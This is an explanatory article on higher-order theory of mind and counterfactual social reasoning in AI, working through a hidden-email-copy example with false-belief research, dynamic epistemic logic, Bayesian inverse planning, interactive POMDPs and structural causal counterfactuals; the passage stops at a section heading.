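# Higher-order theory of mind and counterfactual social reasoning over time in AI systems

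## What are nested beliefs and social counterfactuals?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to other people and use them to explain or predict behavior. Often these beliefs are about plain facts, as when a man pats his pockets because he thinks his keys are in one of them. But people also have beliefs about other beliefs, which are called nested beliefs. For example, Ana may think that Carla thinks the meeting is in Room 1. Social counterfactuals are questions about how such beliefs would have developed if the social situation had been different, for instance if Ana had known that Carla received a certain email. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have become interested in reasoning about both nested beliefs and social counterfactuals because software that works among several people has to deal with what those people think of each other.

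### From false beliefs to beliefs about beliefs

The term "theory of mind" goes back to a 1978 article in which David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have one. To ask the same about children, psychologists needed a test that a child could not pass just by knowing the facts. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published one in 1983. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone then moves the object to a second place, and the child must point to where the character will look for it. The right answer is the first place, because the character did not see the move and now has a false belief about where the object is. A child who answers from their own knowledge points to the second place and fails.

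The *Theory of Mind* entry in PsychTable, an online catalogue of proposed psychological adaptations, reprints the abstract of the 1983 study. None of the three- to four-year-olds got two such stories right, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Poor memory explains little of this, since children in the middle group had forgotten where the object started in only about 20% of their errors. The children who passed could usually also say how the character would act on the false belief. They expected the character to direct a friend to the first place and a rival to the second, where the object really was. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) reports that children worldwide make the same shift from consistently wrong to consistently right answers, typically in the preschool years. Researchers still dispute whether infants or apes understand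 false beliefs.

Perner and Wimmer took the next step in 1985 with a story that Blackburn, Braüner and Polyanskaya (2015) summarize in *Second-order false-beliefs, language and logic*. John and Mary see an ice-cream truck in the park and then part. Later, each hears that the truck has gone to the church, but neither learns that the other has heard. The child is asked where John thinks Mary will go to buy ice cream. The correct answer is the park, because although both know where the truck is, John is wrong about what Mary believes. As Kyriakopoulou and Vosniadou (2020) explain in *Theory of Mind, Personal Epistemology, and Science Learning*, the child has to keep John's mistake separate from what the child knows about where the truck is and what Mary really thinks.

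Children pass second-order false-belief tasks later than first-order ones. Kloo (2020), in *Knowing minds*, puts the delay at about two years, while Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds' Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, put it at one to three years. Some psychologists think the delay occurs because children must first grasp that a belief can be about another belief. Others think it occurs because the longer stories and sentences demand more memory and language.

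### How to count the orders

The order of a nested belief is the number of believers it names, not counting the person who answers the question. "Ana thinks the meeting is in Room 2" is first-order, and "Ana thinks that Carla thinks the meeting is in Room 1" is second-order. Higher-order means second-order or above. Kyriakopoulou and Vosniadou used a third-order story about a captured soldier whose interrogators want to know where his army's tanks are. He tells them the truth because he thinks they will think he wants to mislead them.

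Not everyone counts this way, which causes confusion when people compare results. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2024) counts the respondent's own mental state as the first order. "I think you believe that she knows" is therefore third-order in that paper, but second-order if the respondent's "I think" is not counted. The paper's orders 2 to 6 are orders 1 to 5 in the count used here. A footnote in *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks* traces the split to two research traditions. Most studies of adults include the respondent, while studies of child development do not.

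### The moved meeting

An invented story illustrates all of these ideas. Ana, Ben and Carla have a meeting in Room 1, and all three know it. Ben moves the meeting to Room 2. He emails Ana about the change, with a hidden copy to Carla. Ana assumes nobody has told Carla, so she sends Carla a note saying that Ben has moved the meeting to Room 2.

*Common Knowledge in Email Exchanges* (Sietsma and Apt, 2011) models email using a formal logic of knowledge. In this model, only the sender knows the full list of hidden recipients. A hidden recipient knows that she is on the list, and an open recipient sees only the other open recipients. So Ana cannot tell whether Carla got a copy, and a more careful Ana would be unsure. Ana forms a false belief because she treats the visible list as the whole list.

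Suppose also that everyone reads their messages and expects the others to, that Ben and Carla both guess how Ana will take the email, and that Ben never hears of the note. Not counting people's beliefs about their own beliefs, the three people have three first-order beliefs about the room, six second-order beliefs and twelve third-order beliefs. The table lists them all and marks a belief "false" if it is wrong about what it describes.

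| Who thinks the meeting is where | Before the note | After the note |
|---|---|---|
| *First order* | | |
| Ana, Ben and Carla, each for themselves | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| *Second order* | | |
| Ana thinks that Carla thinks | Room 1 (false) | Room 2 |
| The other five | Room 2 | Room 2 |
| *Third order* | | |
| Carla thinks that Ana thinks that Carla thinks | Room 1 | Room 2 |
| Ben thinks that Ana thinks that Carla thinks | Room 1 | Room 1 (false) |
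| Ana thinks that Ben thinks that Carla thinks | Room 1 (false) | Room 1 (false) |
| Ana thinks that Carla thinks that Ana thinks | Room 1 (false) | Room 2 |
| Ana thinks that Carla thinks that Ben thinks | Room 1 (false) | Room 2 |
| The other seven | Room 2 | Room 2 |

Before the note, all four false beliefs are Ana's, and they all come from her mistaken assumption that Carla has heard nothing. Because of that assumption, Ana also thinks Carla believes that Ana and Ben still expect Room 1. Carla is right about Ana. Her third-order belief, that Ana thinks Carla expects Room 1, is true even though Room 1 is the wrong room.

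The note changes what Ana thinks about Carla and what Carla thinks Ana thinks about her, but Carla learns nothing new about the room from it. Ben is now wrong for the first time, because he still assumes that Ana believes Carla is uninformed. Ana still thinks Ben thinks Carla is uninformed, because she didn't learn about the hidden copy from her exchange with Carla.

The story shares a weakness with the ice-cream task. Before the note, the right answer to "Where does Ana think Carla will go?" is Room 1. Someone who answers "Room 2" might be reporting either where the meeting is or where Carla thinks it is, and we can't tell which from the answer. Arslan and colleagues avoided this problem in a story about hidden chocolate by having a third person move the chocolate once more, unseen. Here, a burst pipe could force the meeting into Room 3 before any of the three hears of it. "Room 3" would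 then match the facts, "Room 2" would match Carla's belief, and "Room 1" would still be correct. When Arslan and colleagues tried their version on five- and six-year-olds, most of the wrong answers were first-order, giving where a character thought the chocolate was rather than where it actually was.

Counting believers can also make a question look harder than it is. "Ben thinks that Carla thinks that Ben thinks the meeting is in Room 2" names three believers, but Ben's email is enough to settle it, since he sent it and she received it. "Carla thinks that Ana thinks that Carla thinks the meeting is in Room 1" also names three, but settling it takes two events, the email and the original arrangement, which is the last thing Ana believes Carla heard. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) introduces the term "effective order" for the number of distinct events needed to settle such a chain believer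 by believer, and reports that many questions labelled higher-order have a much lower effective order.

### If Ben had copied Carla openly

In a version with one change, Ben sends the same email at the same moment but puts Carla's name where Ana can see it. Carla still reads it and thinks the meeting is in Room 2. Ana sees Carla's name and concludes that Carla knows, so she doesn't send a note. All twenty-one beliefs in the table are now "Room 2", and none is false.

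This is a social counterfactual, a question about what people would have believed, felt or done if some part of the social context had been different. Social context means the roles, relationships, norms, setting and access to information that shape an interaction. Here, a very small part of Ana's access to information changes, namely whether she can see one name.

Everyone's first-order beliefs are the same in both versions, so a reasoner who tracked only what each person thinks about the room would find no difference and could not explain why the note disappears. The explanation is a second-order belief, what Ana thinks about Carla. So at least some social counterfactuals require reasoning about nested beliefs. Tracking nested beliefs does not obviously require counterfactual reasoning, because someone could fill in the table correctly by noting who received which message and still not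 know what would have happened with an open copy.

In both versions, Ana ends up correctly thinking that Carla expects Room 2, but other beliefs differ. The hidden copy and the note leave Ben with a false belief about Ana, and Ana with a false belief about Ben. With the open copy, neither false belief arises. Answering the counterfactual therefore means running the story forward again from the email, one step at a time, rather than just correcting Ana's belief at the end.

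To do that, one has to decide what stays the same. Ben still moves the meeting, people still read their email, and Ana still tends to warn colleagues. Causal models provide an exact way to state these choices. Other changes to the context give less certain answers. If the office had a firm rule that whoever moves a meeting tells everyone due to attend, Ana would probably have assumed that Carla knew, whether or not Carla's copy of the email was hidden. If Ana and Carla were on bad terms, Ana might have held the same false belief and kept quiet. The story doesn't include enough information about these people to settle either case, so a fair test question would have to supply the missing facts.

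Ana, Ben and Carla have interdependent perspectives, meaning that a change in one person's view of the situation or of the others changes the others' views too. For example, if Ana sees Carla's name, Carla and Ben both stop thinking that Ana thinks Carla is uninformed.

### The proposal to combine the two

In the position paper *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and Morency (2024) call for AI systems that can reason about both nested beliefs and social counterfactuals. They set out four technical problems for what they call Social-AI, meaning agents that can perceive, reason about and respond to the feelings, behaviour and thinking of others. One is the problem of multiple perspectives, which they say requires higher-order theory of mind and "counterfactual social reasoning over time", as several parts of a changing social context affect interdependent perspectives.

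Mathur and colleagues reason that social facts such as rapport depend on how the people involved see them. Two people may see their rapport differently, so an agent has no neutral fact to look up. How each person's view develops depends on context. Strangers judge rapport from different evidence than old friends do, and a doctor's office has different norms and roles from a conversation between colleagues. These views also influence each other. The paper gives the example of a hospital patient and an assistive agent who meet occasionally and each adjust their view of the other between meetings.

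They also thought existing research was too narrow for this. Work on theory of mind in AI had used moving shapes, generated dialogues and synthetic videos, which they considered useful but limited. Their search of the wider literature found 3,257 papers from 1979 to 2023. The representative papers they examined focused on brief episodes, with comparatively little on interactions lasting hours, days or years.

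The questions they left open are mostly about design. How can a model perceive several perspectives that exist at once and depend on each other? Is one joint model of an interaction better than a separate model for each person? When people meet only intermittently, how should an agent update its picture of what each thinks of the others? They asked for detailed benchmarks in natural social settings but acknowledged that material for them was scarce. Few shared datasets followed real interactions over long periods, and researchers had no shared infrastructure for testing a method on the same person in pairs and then in groups. Annotating one minute of interaction could take a trained annotator more than an hour.

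The paper proposes a research agenda and reports no experiment to support its claim that agents need both abilities. It is also unclear about how the two relate. Its glossary describes theory of mind as involving counterfactual reasoning about social situations, which would make counterfactual reasoning part of theory of mind, but the later passage lists them as separate requirements. The example of the moved meeting gives some reason to separate them, since one can describe what everyone believes without being able to say what they would have believed if events had gone differently.

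These abilities have practical uses in mediation, negotiation and group assistance. A mediator has to know what each side thinks the other wants, and often whether an offer would have been better received from someone else. Street and colleagues suggest that language models with higher-order theory of mind might help arbitrate conflicts among several parties. In negotiation, they note, artificial agents that reason at higher orders gain an advantage over those that do not, and the same skill could be used to manipulate. Group assistance is the most ordinary use. *GroupMemBench* (2026), a test of AI memory in group conversations, requires a system to keep track of which user believes what. *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* (2026) requires models to keep second- and third-order beliefs consistent among four characters as a story develops.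 An assistant with access to Ben's mailbox would face a similar problem when Ana began her note. It could save her the trouble by telling her that Carla already knows, but that would reveal the copy Ben chose to hide.

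## How can nested beliefs be represented and updated exactly?

In the moved-meeting example, the number of beliefs doubles with each additional order of belief, so a list of them quickly gets long. The list also has no rule for updating it when someone sends another message. Formal accounts replace the list with a small structure that determines every belief on it, and a rule for updating that structure. Dynamic epistemic logic tracks which situations each person considers possible. Probabilistic models also track how likely each person thinks those situations are, and they connect beliefs to behavior.

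### Worlds and arrows

A possible world is one way things might be, with every relevant fact settled. *Epistemic Logic and Information Update* (Baltag, van Ditmarsch and Moss, 2009) begins with an example in which Amina knows that a coin is lying flat in a closed box. She considers two worlds possible, heads and tails. She believes whatever is true in every world she considers possible, so she believes that the coin shows heads or tails but doesn't believe that it shows heads. When she opens the box and sees heads, she discards the tails world.

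With several people, each person's set of possibilities can differ, and it can also differ from world to world. Logicians draw these possibilities as arrows. If Ana has an arrow from world w to world v, then in w she considers v possible. All of Ana's arrows together make up her accessibility relation. The truth clause for belief is then:

Ana believes p at world w if and only if p is true at every world that Ana's arrows from w lead to.

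Because p can itself be a statement about someone's beliefs, this rule covers nested beliefs of every order. To check whether Carla thinks that Ana thinks the meeting is in Room 2, we follow Carla's arrows, then Ana's arrows from wherever Carla's ended, and see which room the meeting is in there.

After Ben's email and before Ana's note, the moved meeting needs three worlds. Each person has one arrow from each world.

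| World | What happened | Room | Ana's arrow leads to | Ben's arrow leads to | Carla's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied (actual) | Ben moved the meeting and told Ana and Carla | 2 | Uncopied | Copied | Copied |
| Uncopied | Ben moved the meeting and told only Ana | 2 | Uncopied | Uncopied | Unmoved |
| Unmoved | Nothing | 1 | Unmoved | Unmoved | Unmoved |

Carla's arrow from Copied leads back to Copied, because she got the email. Ana's arrow from Copied leads to Uncopied, and from there Carla's arrow leads to Unmoved, where the meeting is in Room 1. So Carla thinks that Ana thinks that Carla thinks the meeting is in Room 1. Following the arrows in this way gives all twenty-one beliefs in the earlier table as they stood before the note, along with the higher-order beliefs that the table left out.

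The meeting is in Room 2 in both the Copied and Uncopied worlds, but Carla's beliefs differ between them. Baltag and colleagues point out that plain facts are not enough to tell the worlds in these models apart, since two worlds may differ only in their arrows.

Ana's arrow from Copied doesn't lead back to Copied, which means that she has ruled out the actual world. False beliefs require this, and it is why belief needs a different logic from knowledge. Nobody can know something false, so in a logic of knowledge every world must have an arrow to itself. The usual logic of knowledge, S5, goes further and sorts the worlds into groups that a person cannot tell apart. The usual logic of belief, KD45, allows the actual world to drop out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) explains, it keeps three weaker conditions:

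- Every world has at least one arrow leading from it, so nobody believes a contradiction.
- If arrows lead from w to v and from v to u, an arrow also leads from w to u. People then believe that they believe what they do.
- If arrows lead from w to both v and u, an arrow also leads from v to u. People then recognize what they don't believe.

The arrows in the moved-meeting story satisfy all three conditions. Under the S5 conditions, Ana would need an arrow from Copied to itself, which would make her unsure what Carla thinks, whereas in the story she is wrong about it.

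### How an email changes the model

Dynamic epistemic logic also explains where the three worlds come from. In 1998 Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki proposed drawing events in the same way as worlds. People can be unsure or mistaken about which event has just happened, so each person has arrows between events too. An event model lists the possible events, everyone's arrows between them, and, for each event, a precondition that must be true for it to happen. Some versions also list how each event changes the facts. *DEL-ToM* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses one of these versions to check a language model's reasoning about beliefs step by step.

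The model of Ben's email has three events. In the first, Ben moves the meeting and emails Ana with a hidden copy to Carla. In the second, he moves it and emails only Ana. In the third, nothing happens. The first two events both put the meeting in Room 2. Ana's arrow from the first event leads to the second, and Carla's arrow from the second leads to the third. All other arrows lead from an event back to itself.

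The product update combines the old model with the event model as follows:

1. Pair each old world with each event whose precondition is true in that world. These pairs are the new worlds.
2. Give a person an arrow from one pair to another only if that person has an arrow between the two old worlds and an arrow between the two events.
3. Copy the facts from the old world into each pair, and then apply the event's effects.

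Before the email there was one world, in which the meeting was in Room 1, and everyone's arrow led from that world back to itself. Combining that world with each of the three events gives three pairs, Copied, Uncopied and Unmoved, with exactly the arrows in the table.

Preconditions rule out nothing in this example, because any of the three events could have happened. They do rule things out in an example from *Dynamic Proof Theory for Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Lerouvillois and Poggiolesi, 2026). Anne has a letter that would tell her whether some statement is true, and Bob doesn't know whether she has opened it. There are two worlds, one where the statement is true and one where it is false, and three events, in which Anne reads that it is true, reads that it is false, or leaves the letter closed. She can read that the statement is true only in the world where it is true, and that it is false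 only in the world where it is false, so four of the six pairs of world and event are possible. Bob has arrows between all three events, so he cannot rule out that Anne knows the answer. A more careful Ana would be similarly uncertain, with arrows to both of Ben's possible emails and no settled belief about which room Carla expects.

If Ben copies Carla openly, the event model has only one event, and everyone's arrow leads back to it. The update produces a single world, in which the meeting is in Room 2. Every chain of arrows ends in that world, so it is common belief that the meeting is in Room 2. Everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end.

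With the hidden copy, all three people also believe that the meeting is in Room 2, but this is not common belief, because following Ana's arrow and then Carla's leads to Room 1. The two versions of the story start from the same model and differ only in the event applied to it, so the logic gives what everyone would believe in each. It doesn't determine which alternative event to consider, or whether Ana would still write her note.

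### When people find out they were wrong

The product update fails when a message contradicts what someone believes. Suppose that before Ana writes her note, Carla tells the other two that she already knows about Room 2. Everyone trusts her, so the update removes the worlds where her statement is false, leaving only Copied. Ana's only arrow from Copied led to Uncopied, which the update removed, so she now considers no world possible. Under the truth clause, she believes whatever is true at every world her arrows lead to. With no arrows, this condition holds for every statement, so she believes both that the meeting is in Room 1 and that it is in Room 2.

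Ana's note causes the same problem in Ana's beliefs about Carla. Carla already knows about Room 2, so the note doesn't disrupt her actual beliefs. But Ana thinks the actual world is Uncopied, where Carla has ruled out Room 2. If the note counts as a trusted announcement, it leaves Carla with no arrows from Uncopied. Ana then thinks that Carla believes everything, when Ana should only think that Carla now expects Room 2.

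Plausibility models fix this by ranking the worlds that a person's information leaves open. People believe whatever is true in the worlds they rank as most plausible, but they don't rule out the others. Ana cannot see hidden recipients, so her information leaves both Copied and Uncopied open, and she ranks Uncopied higher. In Uncopied, Carla's information leaves both Uncopied and Unmoved open, and she ranks Unmoved higher. Before anyone says anything more, all the beliefs are the same as in the plain model. When Carla announces that she knows, Uncopied is eliminated and Copied becomes Ana's most plausible world, so Ana correctly thinks that Carla expects Room 2.

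The rankings can also be updated to account for Ana's note. Alexandru Baltag and Sonja Smets developed a version of the product update that ranks each new world by how plausible its event is and uses the old ranking to break ties. If Ben thinks it most plausible that nobody has written anything since his email, applying this rule to Ana's note gives five worlds and all twenty-one beliefs in the "after the note" column of the earlier table.

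Statements about a listener's own beliefs need extra care. Carla might say to Ana, "I know about the move, and you think I don't." This is true when Carla says it but becomes false as soon as Ana accepts it. Logicians call such statements Moore sentences. Ana should conclude that the sentence was true just before Carla spoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry therefore distinguishes revising beliefs about a fixed past situation from revising beliefs about a situation that includes those beliefs.

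In *Epistemic Proactivity via Reasoning about Beliefs and Expectations using Plausibility Models*, Bolander and Grosinger use rankings to work out when someone's false belief is worth correcting. In their example, a robot named Rob knows that a dispenser contains salt, but Hanna thinks it contains sugar. She also thinks that a blue car behind her house is red. If she is about to sweeten her coffee, Rob should tell her about the salt before she tastes it, but he may never need to mention the car. To model this, they separate what Hanna now expects of a future situation from what she will believe once she is in it. They note that their framework could also describe counterfactual situations, though they apply it only to future ones.

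In all these models, answering a question about a high-order belief mostly means following more arrows. Events add more computation, because each update can multiply the number of worlds by the number of events in the event model. Ten updates with three events each could turn one world into as many as 59,049. This is a reason to consider how many events a question depends on, as effective order does, as well as how many believers it involves.

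### Working backwards from behavior

A ranking puts one world above another without giving the size of the gap. An event model also has to specify who saw what, while in practice people often have to infer this from how others behave. Probabilistic models handle both problems. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, start from the expectation that people act sensibly to get what they want, given what they believe. A planning model uses this expectation to predict actions from beliefs and desires. Inverse planning then applies Bayes' rule to run the prediction backwards:

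P(beliefs and desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs and desires) × P(beliefs and desires)

The last term, the prior, is how probable those beliefs and desires seemed before the person acted. The term before it, the likelihood, is how probable the actions would be if the person had those beliefs and desires.

Suppose that before writing her note, Ana thinks there is a 0.1 probability that Carla knows about the move. She then sees Carla walking towards Room 2. Ana thinks Carla would do this with probability 0.9 if she knew and 0.2 if she didn't, since people walk down corridors for all sorts of reasons. The probability that Carla knows is now

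(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3.

Ana still thinks Carla probably hasn't heard, so she may well send the note, but she is much less sure than she was. Another independent clue of the same strength would raise her probability that Carla has heard to about 0.69.

Desires affect the result too. If there is a coffee machine next to Room 2 and Carla usually wants coffee at this hour, an uninformed Carla might walk that way with probability 0.6. The same walk then raises Ana's probability only from 0.1 to one in seven. Because the same action can have different explanations, later models infer several mental states at once. The model in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) infers beliefs and desires together. The model in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues,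 2017) also infers what a person has seen from their movements.

Bayes' rule has a similar weakness to the plain product update. Baltag and colleagues compare discarding a world to updating a probability distribution on new evidence. If Ana had assigned zero probability to Carla knowing, no amount of walking could have raised it. If Carla had then done something that only an informed person could do, Bayes' rule would have required dividing by zero. A prior of 0.1 keeps the possibility open, much as a low plausibility ranking does.

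### Agents that model each other

Inverse planning starts with one person watching another. When both act and watch each other, each has to plan around the other's beliefs. The interactive POMDP models this situation. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes an agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. It specifies the possible states, actions, observations and rewards, and the probabilities of moving between states and of making each observation.

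*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) illustrates this with a game in which a player faces two doors, one hiding a prize worth 10 points and the other a tiger. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points. The player can listen for growls, which loses 1 point, but hears them from the wrong side 15% of the time. With one move left, opening a door has a higher expected payoff than listening only if the player is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. A player who starts at even odds is 85% sure after one growl and about 97% sure after two from the same side.

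Suppose a second player can also open doors. An ordinary POMDP has to treat that player's actions as random noise, which makes earlier growls less informative because the tiger may have moved since. It also gives the first player no way to learn what the other is like. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore include a model of the other agent in the state, covering that agent's beliefs, preferences and abilities. Agents cannot see or directly alter each other's models. For example, Ana cannot directly change what Carla believes, but she can send Carla a note and predict how Carla will interpret it.

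If the other agent's model contains a model of the first agent, and so on forever, nobody can compute an exact answer. Practical versions stop at a chosen level. *Multi-Agent Decentralized Belief Propagation on Graphs* (2020) gives the definition compactly. At level l, the states an agent considers are

S × Mₗ₋₁,

where S is the set of physical states and Mₗ₋₁ is the set of possible models of the other agent one level down. At the bottom, an agent has beliefs only about the physical world. In the count of orders used here, a level-1 agent can therefore have second-order beliefs, and a level-2 agent can have third-order beliefs. Models of level-k play in game theory stop the regress in a similar way.

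Carla's view of Ana shows how a level-2 update works. Carla notices that Ana saw her walking towards Room 2. She thinks Ana is equally likely to be unsuspecting or suspicious. An unsuspecting Ana started with a 0.1 probability that Carla knew, and a suspicious Ana, who knows Ben's habits, started with 0.5. Carla works out that seeing the walk would raise this probability to 1/3 for the unsuspecting Ana and 9/11, or about 0.82, for the suspicious one. If Ana writes notes only to people who probably haven't heard, the unsuspecting Ana will write and the suspicious one won't. So when a note arrives, Carla concludes that Ana was unsuspecting and thought Carla probably didn't know.

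The computation grows quickly with the depth of nesting. If each agent considers ten candidate models of the other, a level-1 agent needs ten models. At level 2, each of those ten contains ten more, making 110, and at level 3 the total is 1,110 unless some models can share parts. For each candidate, the agent has to work out what the other agent would do, what it would then observe, and how it would update its beliefs. Adding agents also increases memory needs, which *Individual Planning in Agent Populations* (2015) describes as growing exponentially with the number of agents. The paper cites an earlier method that handled five agents without exploiting any special structure in the problem. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) reduces the computation by approximating the beliefs with random samples.

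### What logic and probability each leave out

Logic is better suited to the structure of the moved meeting. It can represent exactly how a hidden copy differs from an open one, to any depth. It can also express common belief, which involves infinitely many orders, so an agent who stops at a finite level can only approximate it. But the basic logic has no degrees of belief and does not explain why Carla would go anywhere. It also assumes that people see every consequence of what they believe, a useful but unrealistic assumption that Baltag and colleagues compare to studying motion on a frictionless plane.

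Probabilistic models can use weak evidence and connect beliefs to desires and actions, but someone has to supply the numbers, and the conclusion may depend heavily on them, as in the coffee machine example. Researchers have combined the approaches, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* covers versions of the logic that include probabilities.

Probabilistic models also tend to fit one situation at a time. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) consider them the dominant way to formalize theory of mind, but point out that a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, has a fixed set of variables. A network for what Ana thinks Carla thinks would need rebuilding to include a fourth colleague or another level of belief. They address this with memo, a programming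 language with built-in terms such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". A modeler can combine these terms to write a new probabilistic model for any number of people and levels. Dynamic epistemic logic is similarly flexible because its belief rule applies to any statement, including statements about beliefs.

### Starting from what people have been told

*The Theory of Mind Utility* (Gurney and Marsella, 2026) argues that existing accounts explain too little about how beliefs form. Its own account starts with a person's information history: what they encountered, in what order, from whom, and how credible the source was.

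Gurney and Marsella's main example is a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Sam cannot see inside, so if she has only read the label, she thinks the bag contains chocolate. If a trusted friend has told her that it contains popcorn and that she should ignore the label, she believes the friend, even though she read the label last. The basic version of dynamic epistemic logic can represent the order of these messages but not degrees of trust in their sources. Gurney and Marsella also say that Bayesian models generally take beliefs as given. This seems too strong for the 2017 model, which infers beliefs and perceptions from movement, but that model is not designed to weigh a friend's word against a label.

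In the Theory of Mind Utility, an observer represents a situation as a graph whose nodes are people and states of affairs, and whose links have types such as belief, trust and desire. The observer proposes graphs and scores each from 0 to 1 on how well it explains the other person's behavior. If the scores are good enough, the observer adopts the best graph. Otherwise, the links behind the failed explanations lose some credibility in future attempts and never fully regain it.

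This suits Ana's mistake well, because her history for Carla includes the original arrangement but wrongly omits Ben's email. Gurney and Marsella predict that someone who underestimates what another person has been exposed to will fail to consider beliefs that person may hold. The account also distinguishes a false belief from no belief. Ana thinks Carla wrongly expects Room 1, whereas a colleague who had never heard of the meeting would have no belief about its room. A basic possible-worlds model represents that colleague in the same way as someone who knows about the meeting but is unsure where it is, with arrows to worlds of both kinds.

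In this account, an observer cannot reason more deeply than their own capacity allows, or attribute more depth to someone than they think that person is capable of. The number of branches at depth k also shrinks according to ⌊S × ρᵏ⌋, where S is the observer's capacity, ρ is a decay rate between 0 and 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. The simulation's default values of S = 3 and ρ = 0.5 give zero branches at depth two, so the observer can represent what Carla thinks about the room, but not what Carla thinks Ana thinks. Gurney and Marsella raise ρ to 0.8 for a separate test at depth two, which also allows one branch at depth three.

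Its confidence measure does not behave like a probability. In the simulation, confidence after several candidate explanations is one minus the product of their misfits, where each misfit is one minus the explanation's score. Two rival explanations that each score 0.7 give 1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.91, which passes the default threshold of 0.90. Bayes' rule would give two equally good explanations with equal priors a probability of one half each. Gurney and Marsella acknowledge that high confidence means only that the behavior makes sense, not that the chosen explanation is the only good one. If a system used this measure to decide whether to send Carla a note, its confidence that it understood her behavior could be high even without good evidence that she was uninformed.

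So far the support for the account comes from a simulation with hand-picked settings and no data from human participants. In the popcorn example, the full model attributed the right belief to Sam, and it still did when Gurney and Marsella removed either the trust in the friend or the friend's instruction to ignore the label. When they removed both, it switched to the chocolate belief. The simulation's scoring ignores the order in which messages arrive, so it doesn't test the claim that order shapes what people believe.

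## What does it mean to ask what people would have believed?

Dynamic epistemic logic does not specify which alternative to consider in a social counterfactual or what people would then have done. Philosophers and computer scientists have general accounts of how to settle both questions, but these accounts need additions when people can find out about the counterfactual change or misunderstand their situation.

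### The closest world

The philosopher David Lewis explained counterfactuals by what happens in the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. According to Schwarz's *Lewis on Counterfactuals, Similarity, and Morgenbesser's Coin*, "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if and only if either A holds in no world, or some world with both A and C is closer to the actual world than any world with A but not C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* notes two constraints on closeness: any two worlds can be compared, with ties allowed, and no other world is as close to the actual world as the actual world itself.

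The hard part is deciding what counts as similar. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) ranked three criteria: first, avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature; second, maximizing the region that perfectly matches actual history; and third, avoiding small, local violations. He gave approximate similarity in particular facts little or no weight. So the closest world in which Ben leaves Carla off the email is exactly like ours until shortly before he sends it. Then a "small miracle" happens, such as a few neurons firing differently, and events follow the ordinary laws again.

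On Lewis's account, the past usually stays as it was, so "backtracking" counterfactuals, which claim that something earlier would have been different, are usually false (Pruss, 2003, *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*). Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that Lewis's ranking of worlds often fails to produce this difference between past and future, because of how irreversible physical processes behave. A more practical problem for the moved meeting is that ranking whole worlds gives us no procedure for working out whether Ana writes a note.

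### Infer, change, recompute

The computer scientist Judea Pearl prefers a "structural" account, which does give a procedure. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) sets out its parts. A structural causal model has background variables, whose values come from outside the model, and other variables, each with an equation that gives its value. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. It serves the same purpose as Lewis's miracle, and Pearl has argued that the two accounts are essentially equivalent.

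A model of the moved meeting needs five variables.

| Variable | Values | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | None, hidden or open | Ben's choice, which the model takes as given |
| Considerate | Yes or no | Ana's character, with a prior probability of 0.4 for yes |
| Ana thinks Carla knows | Yes or no | Yes only if the copy is open |
| Note | Yes or no | Yes if Ana is considerate and does not think Carla knows |
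| Carla finds Room 2 | Yes or no | Yes if Carla gets a copy or a note |

In the story, Ben hid the copy and Ana wrote a note. Would Carla have found the room if Ben had not copied her at all? Pearl's method has three steps:

1. **Infer the hidden facts from what happened ("abduction").** In this model only a considerate Ana writes notes. She wrote one, so the probability that she is considerate rises from 0.4 to 1.
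2. **Change one thing ("action").** Set the copy to "none".
3. **Recompute everything that follows ("prediction").** Ana does not think Carla knows, and she is considerate, so she writes the note. Carla finds Room 2 with certainty.

If we didn't know about the note, the answer would be 0.4. The first step causes this difference, and with other evidence we would have reached other answers.

| What happened | Probability that Ana is considerate | Probability that Carla finds Room 2 if Ben doesn't copy her |
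|---|---|---|
| Hidden copy, note | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden copy, no note | 0 | 0 |
| Open copy, no note | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the last row Ana had no reason to write, so her silence reveals nothing about her character.

The certainty in the first row makes sense because Ana couldn't see the hidden copy and so couldn't have reacted to its absence. If Ben had not copied Carla, the situation would have been exactly what Ana took it to be.

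If Ben had copied Carla openly, she would still have found the room, but she would not have learned that Ana is considerate. Suppose Carla also starts with a 0.4 probability that Ana is considerate, and understands when Ana writes notes. In the actual story, the note raises Carla's probability to 1. If Ben had copied her openly, no note would have arrived, and her probability would have stayed at 0.4.

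Whoever answers the question knows from the first step that Ana is considerate in both versions of the story, but Carla in the altered version does not know this. To get her beliefs right, we have to keep the fact true in the altered story without assuming that she knows it. Someone who assumes she does makes the same mistake as a child who answers the false-belief task from their own knowledge.

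### Three questions that sound alike

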